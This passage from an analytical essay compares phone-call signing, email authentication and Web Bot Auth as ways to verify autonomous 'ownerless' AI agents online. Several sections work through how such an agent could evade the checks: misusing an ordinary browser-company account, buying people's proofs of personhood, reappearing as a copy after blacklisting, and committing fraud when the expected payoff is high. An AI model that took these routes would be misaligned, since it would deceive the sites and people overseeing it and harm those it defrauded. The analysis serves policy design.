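Using an intermediary gives the site somebody to complain to. The browser company is identifiable, has money and other customers to lose, and can close the agent's account. In effect, the site relies on the browser company to find an accountable party. How well that works depends on how carefully the company checks its customers and the consequences it faces if it doesn't.

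### Five years of signed phone calls

American phone companies already vouch for their customers in this way. Scammers used to make any number appear on the recipient's phone, which is called spoofing. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the call and states how much it knows about the caller. The levels below come from *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone companies. The percentages come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and gathers its figures from the phone companies that use it.

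| Level | What the phone company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has confirmed the link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, as with many calls from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

In August 2026, 54.8 per cent of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The three levels add up to only 47.5 per cent, and TransNexus doesn't explain the gap. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) put the share at 38.0 per cent. Part of the increase may come from a change in the sample, since *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* drew on "well over a hundred" phone companies and the August figures draw on "hundreds".

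TransNexus doesn't give the share of robocalls that arrive signed, but its figures allow a rough estimate. As a percentage of all calls, signed robocalls come to

$$0.338 \times 1.6 + 0.057 \times 3.8 + 0.080 \times 7.8 \approx 1.4$$

TransNexus reports that 3.2 per cent of all calls are robocalls. If that figure includes unsigned calls, about 43 per cent of robocalls arrive signed. The share rises to about half if the signed calls missing from the table contain robocalls at the average rate.

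On the same assumptions, about 3.5 per cent of unsigned calls are robocalls, barely more than the 3.2 per cent for calls in general. This counts against the separation argument, which predicts that unsigned traffic becomes more suspect as honest callers sign. After about five years and a legal duty to sign, the recipient's phone company can still infer almost nothing from a missing signature about whether a call is a robocall.

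The cause is largely old equipment. The signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, and many smaller companies haven't fully replaced their older networks. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for phone companies, found signatures on 84 per cent of traffic between the largest providers in the first half of 2025, but on only 21 per cent of calls from smaller ones. Many legitimate calls therefore arrive without a signature.

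A signature at level A is more informative, because those calls are half as likely as the average call to be robocalls. But so many calls carry an A that they still account for about 39 per cent of the signed robocalls in the estimate. The FCC cites Numeracle, a caller-identity company, as saying that 48 per cent of illegal calls carry an A.

### How robocallers got good signatures

Some phone companies vouch for callers they haven't checked. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or a B. TNS told the FCC that smaller carriers gave an A to 57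 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with around 8 per cent at certain top carriers. No customer can have a confirmed right to an invalid number, so all of those A signatures were wrong.

In September 2025, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave the best rating, an A, to 89.4 per cent of the calls they signed. In August 2026 they still gave an A to 71 per cent, and a C to another 27 per cent. The drop may reflect more honest signing.

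Robocallers also found ways to avoid the checks. The FCC (2025) says they exploited the growing number of internet phone companies with access to phone numbers. A robocaller with real numbers has less need to spoof. TNS also reports fraud with SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and feed calls into the mobile network. SIM cards that pass phone checks for fake accounts can be used in much the same way.

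The right to sign calls isn't difficult to get. A phone company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and an entry in the FCC's database of measures against robocalls. The FCC complains that nobody checks whether the company is legitimate. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, charges the smallest companies $450 a year. Over 550 companies joined in 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,900.

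Companies usually lose the right for administrative reasons. In 2025, the system's administrator revoked it 99 times over unpaid fees and 99 times over missing revenue data, and later restored it in 60 of those cases. The FCC had ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries from the database, but only seven companies faced revocation after their entries were deleted. STI-GA says that many companies refiled or had another valid entry, and that it wanted to avoid revoking any company's right by mistake. It told FCC staff that it had never permanently removed a company on its own initiative for any reason other than fees or data. It added that some companies accused of false signing had corrected the problem.

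An agent registry run this way would pose little threat to an ownerless agent that paid its fees and filed its forms. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter vetting, regular reports on enforcement and permanent removal of companies that break the rules. It also asked whether to suspend companies immediately when there is evidence of flagrant abuse, since a bad company can send a large number of calls in a few days.

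Robocalls haven't fallen much. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, counted 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that October's count was the lowest since December 2023. Monthly calls were back at 4.1 billion by December 2025. There might have been more robocalls without signatures, but any effect was too small to see in the total.

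Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about illegal robocalls remain well below their 2017 peak. The FTC credits its own enforcement, particularly against internet phone companies that carried the calls. It also sued firms that supplied the dialling software. The decline began years before phone companies were signing calls, so signatures can't have started it. They may have helped enforcement since, because a signature identifies the company that put the call on the network, which STI-GA says makes calls faster to trace. A commissioner's statement published by the FCC (2026) describes the results so far as "uneven".

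### What Gmail could refuse

Email services had more power over senders than phone companies had over callers. A sender can put any address on a message, so email services use three checks to catch false ones. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature that the receiver checks against a key the domain publishes, much as in Web Bot Auth. DMARC links these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain owner specify how receivers should handle messages that fail.

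Google first required some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and unauthenticated messages fell by 75 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google defines these as anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo's definition is less exact. Its representative Marcel Becker told Mailgun, an email delivery company, that any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

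Google's reason for the change closely resembles the cover argument. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders had set up their systems badly, which let attackers hide among them. Once the honest senders authenticated their mail, the attackers would be easier to pick out.

The honest senders largely complied. Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication. Google enforced the rules gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes temporary limits on bulk mail that fails SPF, and Lilley (2025) reports that Gmail also began to reject some messages permanently from November 2025.

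These figures count unauthenticated mail, which isn't the same as spam. In 2023, Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. Even if all 265 billion missing messages had been spam, they would have equalled only about 5 per cent of that.

Spammers can buy a domain, set up all three authentication checks and send messages that pass, because the checks show only that whoever controls the domain allowed the message. For this reason, Google also requires bulk senders to keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent. At 5,000 messages a day, 15 spam reports are enough to reach the limit. A spammer who reaches it can move to another domain or send fewer messages from each of several domains.

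An ownerless agent that emails a few hundred possible customers a day wouldn't be a bulk sender under Google's definition. If it had its own domain, it could authenticate its mail as easily as a small business could. The rules made it harder to pose as somebody else, which an ownerless agent using its own name doesn't need to do.

### The visitors who never sign

Gmail can refuse unauthenticated bulk mail because every honest sender can authenticate. The FCC has proposed a similar ban on accepting unsigned phone calls over internet networks. A website can't refuse unsigned visitors, because nearly all its human visitors are unsigned.

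| | Phone calls | Email | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The caller's phone company | The sender's domain | The agent's operator or browser company |
| Who may sign | Companies that register and pay | Anyone with a domain | Anyone with a web page |
| Who can withdraw trust | The industry body, sometimes after action by the FCC | Each email service | Each site, or Cloudflare for its own list |
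| What happens without a signature | The call usually goes through | Gmail limits or rejects bulk mail | Each site decides |

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves people out. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person would allow that person to be tracked across the web. They also write that a site receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", who could be a person or a program. In their view, the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Edge's harsh policy toward anonymous automation is compatible with this only because Edge first looks for other signs that the visitor is a program.

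A web signature travels inside the request, so it isn't lost on old equipment along the way, as signatures on the phone network can be. If a company signs everything its agents send, nearly all its signatures should arrive. This could make signing spread faster than it did among phone companies, although no law requires it on the web.

Cloudflare's position is also somewhat like Gmail's. It handles traffic for so many websites that agent companies would lose a lot of access if it blocked unsigned agents, so it could probably persuade most large ones to sign. It has much less influence over an agent that runs on a customer's computer without identifying itself, because it would first have to distinguish the agent from the customer.

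### Who keeps the list

A verified lane gives a lot of power to whoever decides which agents belong in it. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticizes Cloudflare's list as "centralized and curated". Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and they can lose their place if their agent becomes inactive. The essay accepts that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers. But Cloudflare could reject a student's new shopping agent for having too few users, and the agent may struggle to gain users because sites block it.

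Meunier and Major's design partly addresses this, because any site can check a signature without asking Cloudflare or having dealt with the agent before. Other companies could keep their own lists. But a small shop won't research an unfamiliar web address, so it will probably use whichever list its security company supplies.

The rule that excludes the student might also exclude a lone ownerless agent, which probably produces little traffic. By contrast, the phone system's low fee and simple forms keep out few small companies but also admit many bad ones. A registry could avoid some of both problems by requiring an accountable party instead of a minimum amount of traffic. The student could give a name and an address, but an ownerless agent would have to borrow or invent them, so keeping it out would depend on how well the registry checks identity.

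### People with reasons to stay anonymous

Treating people as suspect until they prove their identity can also harm legitimate users. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for Deaf people's phone calls, told the FCC that these calls might receive a C rating, leading phone companies to block them or label them as spam. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* also gives the example of a domestic violence shelter that needs to hide its number. A system that judges calls by their signatures can misclassify both kinds of callers as robocallers.

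The web has many more such people. Someone who reads about an illness or contacts a journalist may have good reason not to give a name. A site could leave reading open to everyone and ask for an accountable party only when a visitor rents a server or moves money. That would be reasonably fair to people and would reduce the site's protection only slightly, since an ownerless agent can already read public pages easily. But it would still exclude people who need hosting and can't safely give a name, such as political dissidents who run their own websites.

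### Proof that there is a person

A proof of personhood would show that a real human is behind an account without showing which one. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, wants something like this as part of a wider identity system. He would require human users to have a unique identifier but let them speak anonymously, so that readers could know that a human created a social media account.

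The proof would work best against bulk accounts. The Latvian police estimated that customers of one service had used its 40,000 SIM cards to create about 50 million accounts. If each person could get only one proof, and a site allowed one account per proof, a seller would need 40,000 willing people to open 40,000 accounts there. The price of a fake account would then depend on what people charge for their proof, which would surely be more than the few cents some phone codes cost.

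An ownerless agent may need only one account on each site, so one proof could be enough. Some people would sell theirs, as some households already share their internet connections for a little money. An agent with 120 dollars a month to spare could pay fairly well by that market's standards. The scheme would limit the number of such agents on any one site, since each would need a different person's proof, but it wouldn't exclude an individual agent willing to pay.

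Proof that a human created an account also doesn't show that a human still controls it. A customer may hand the account to an AI agent and then die, and the proof would remain valid. A site could ask for a new proof every few months. This would eventually catch the agent, but it would also catch customers who had lost their phone or forgotten how the scheme works.

Like Cloudflare's anonymous credentials, the proof hides the person's name, so a site could ban the proof after an agent did damage but would have nobody to bill or sue.

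### Stolen keys

A thief who copies a private key can sign as its owner. Meunier and Major's draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the owner can only remove it from the key page and publish a new one. Sites keep accepting the old key until they next fetch the page, and the draft's example lets them keep a copy for a day. Short expiry times limit the use of a copied signature, but a thief with the key can make new signatures.

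This sort of damage can happen in much less than a day. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Sites could fetch the page more often, but that would slow them down and create more traffic. If a site can't reach the page, the draft requires it to keep its old copy, because otherwise an outage at one company would cut off all that company's agents.

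Cloudflare can act sooner for the sites it protects by removing the agent from its list. This would also cut off the legitimate agents that use the same key, so Cloudflare might hesitate if the key belonged to a popular product. The draft advises operators to use different keys for different agents, which would limit the disruption.

An ownerless agent would probably find stealing a key less useful than misusing an ordinary account at a browser company. The owner of a stolen key has a strong reason to replace it, but a browser company may never look at an account if it receives the monthly payment and no complaints. The agent would then stay in the verified lane under a genuine signature.

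### Identifying lawful agents instead of banning them

As part of the same identity system, Ball would give ownerless agents persistent identifiers, so that services could blacklist the criminal ones, freeze their assets and keep trading with the rest. He expects such agents to appear whatever governments do. He thinks a complete ban would push them into crime, and he compares it to the war on drugs.

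Ball's point that agents must keep paying for computing power weakens the comparison with drugs. An agent that can't pay stops running, so a ban that reduced agents' lawful income would drive some to crime and shut others down. Which effect would be larger depends on how much agents could earn from crime, and Ball says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect.

His alternative depends on making a blacklisted identifier expensive to replace. Suppose an agent can gain $G$ from a fraud and expects services to blacklist it with probability $q$. Blacklisting costs it its frozen assets $A$, the price $f$ of a new identifier, and its income $r$ for the $w$ weeks it takes to become trusted again. An agent that cares only about money will commit the fraud unless

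$$G < q\,(A + f + w\,r)$$

Take the agent from the first section, which has 32 dollars a week left after paying for its model. If it has 100 dollars to lose, gets a new identifier free and needs eight weeks to regain trust, blacklisting costs it 356 dollars. With an even chance of getting caught, any fraud worth more than 178 dollars pays. If services trust new identifiers immediately, the threshold falls to 50 dollars, and lower still if the agent moves its money before anyone can freeze it. (Apart from the 32 dollars, the figures are invented.)

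Services could make newcomers wait longer or pay a deposit, but honest newcomers would have to do the same. Agents are also easier to copy than people are. An OpenClaw agent is little more than a few small text files, so a blacklisted one could return as a copy with a clean record.

Ball suggests that services could tie the identifier to the model and blacklist every ownerless agent that runs on it once enough of them had committed crimes. He thinks this would also encourage the AI agents that increasingly do AI research to make future versions of themselves well behaved. But it would punish lawful agents for what others had done, and it would be hard to apply to an agent like MJ Rathbun, which switched between models from several companies.

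Nobody has built such a system, and Ball doubts that the American government could lead the effort, partly because the public distrusts federal identity schemes. He thinks a company or non-profit that doesn't exist yet might have to build one with government help.

If it worked, Ball's system would make it easier for lawful ownerless agents to operate and harder for criminal ones. His ban on anonymous accounts for large-scale computing might not stop the lawful ones from renting servers, because an ownerless agent with an identifier isn't quite anonymous. A hosting company could look up the agent's record, find nothing wrong and rent it a server. If the agent then ran up a bill it couldn't pay, the company could blacklist it and seize whatever was left in its wallet, but would have no owner to pursue for the rest.
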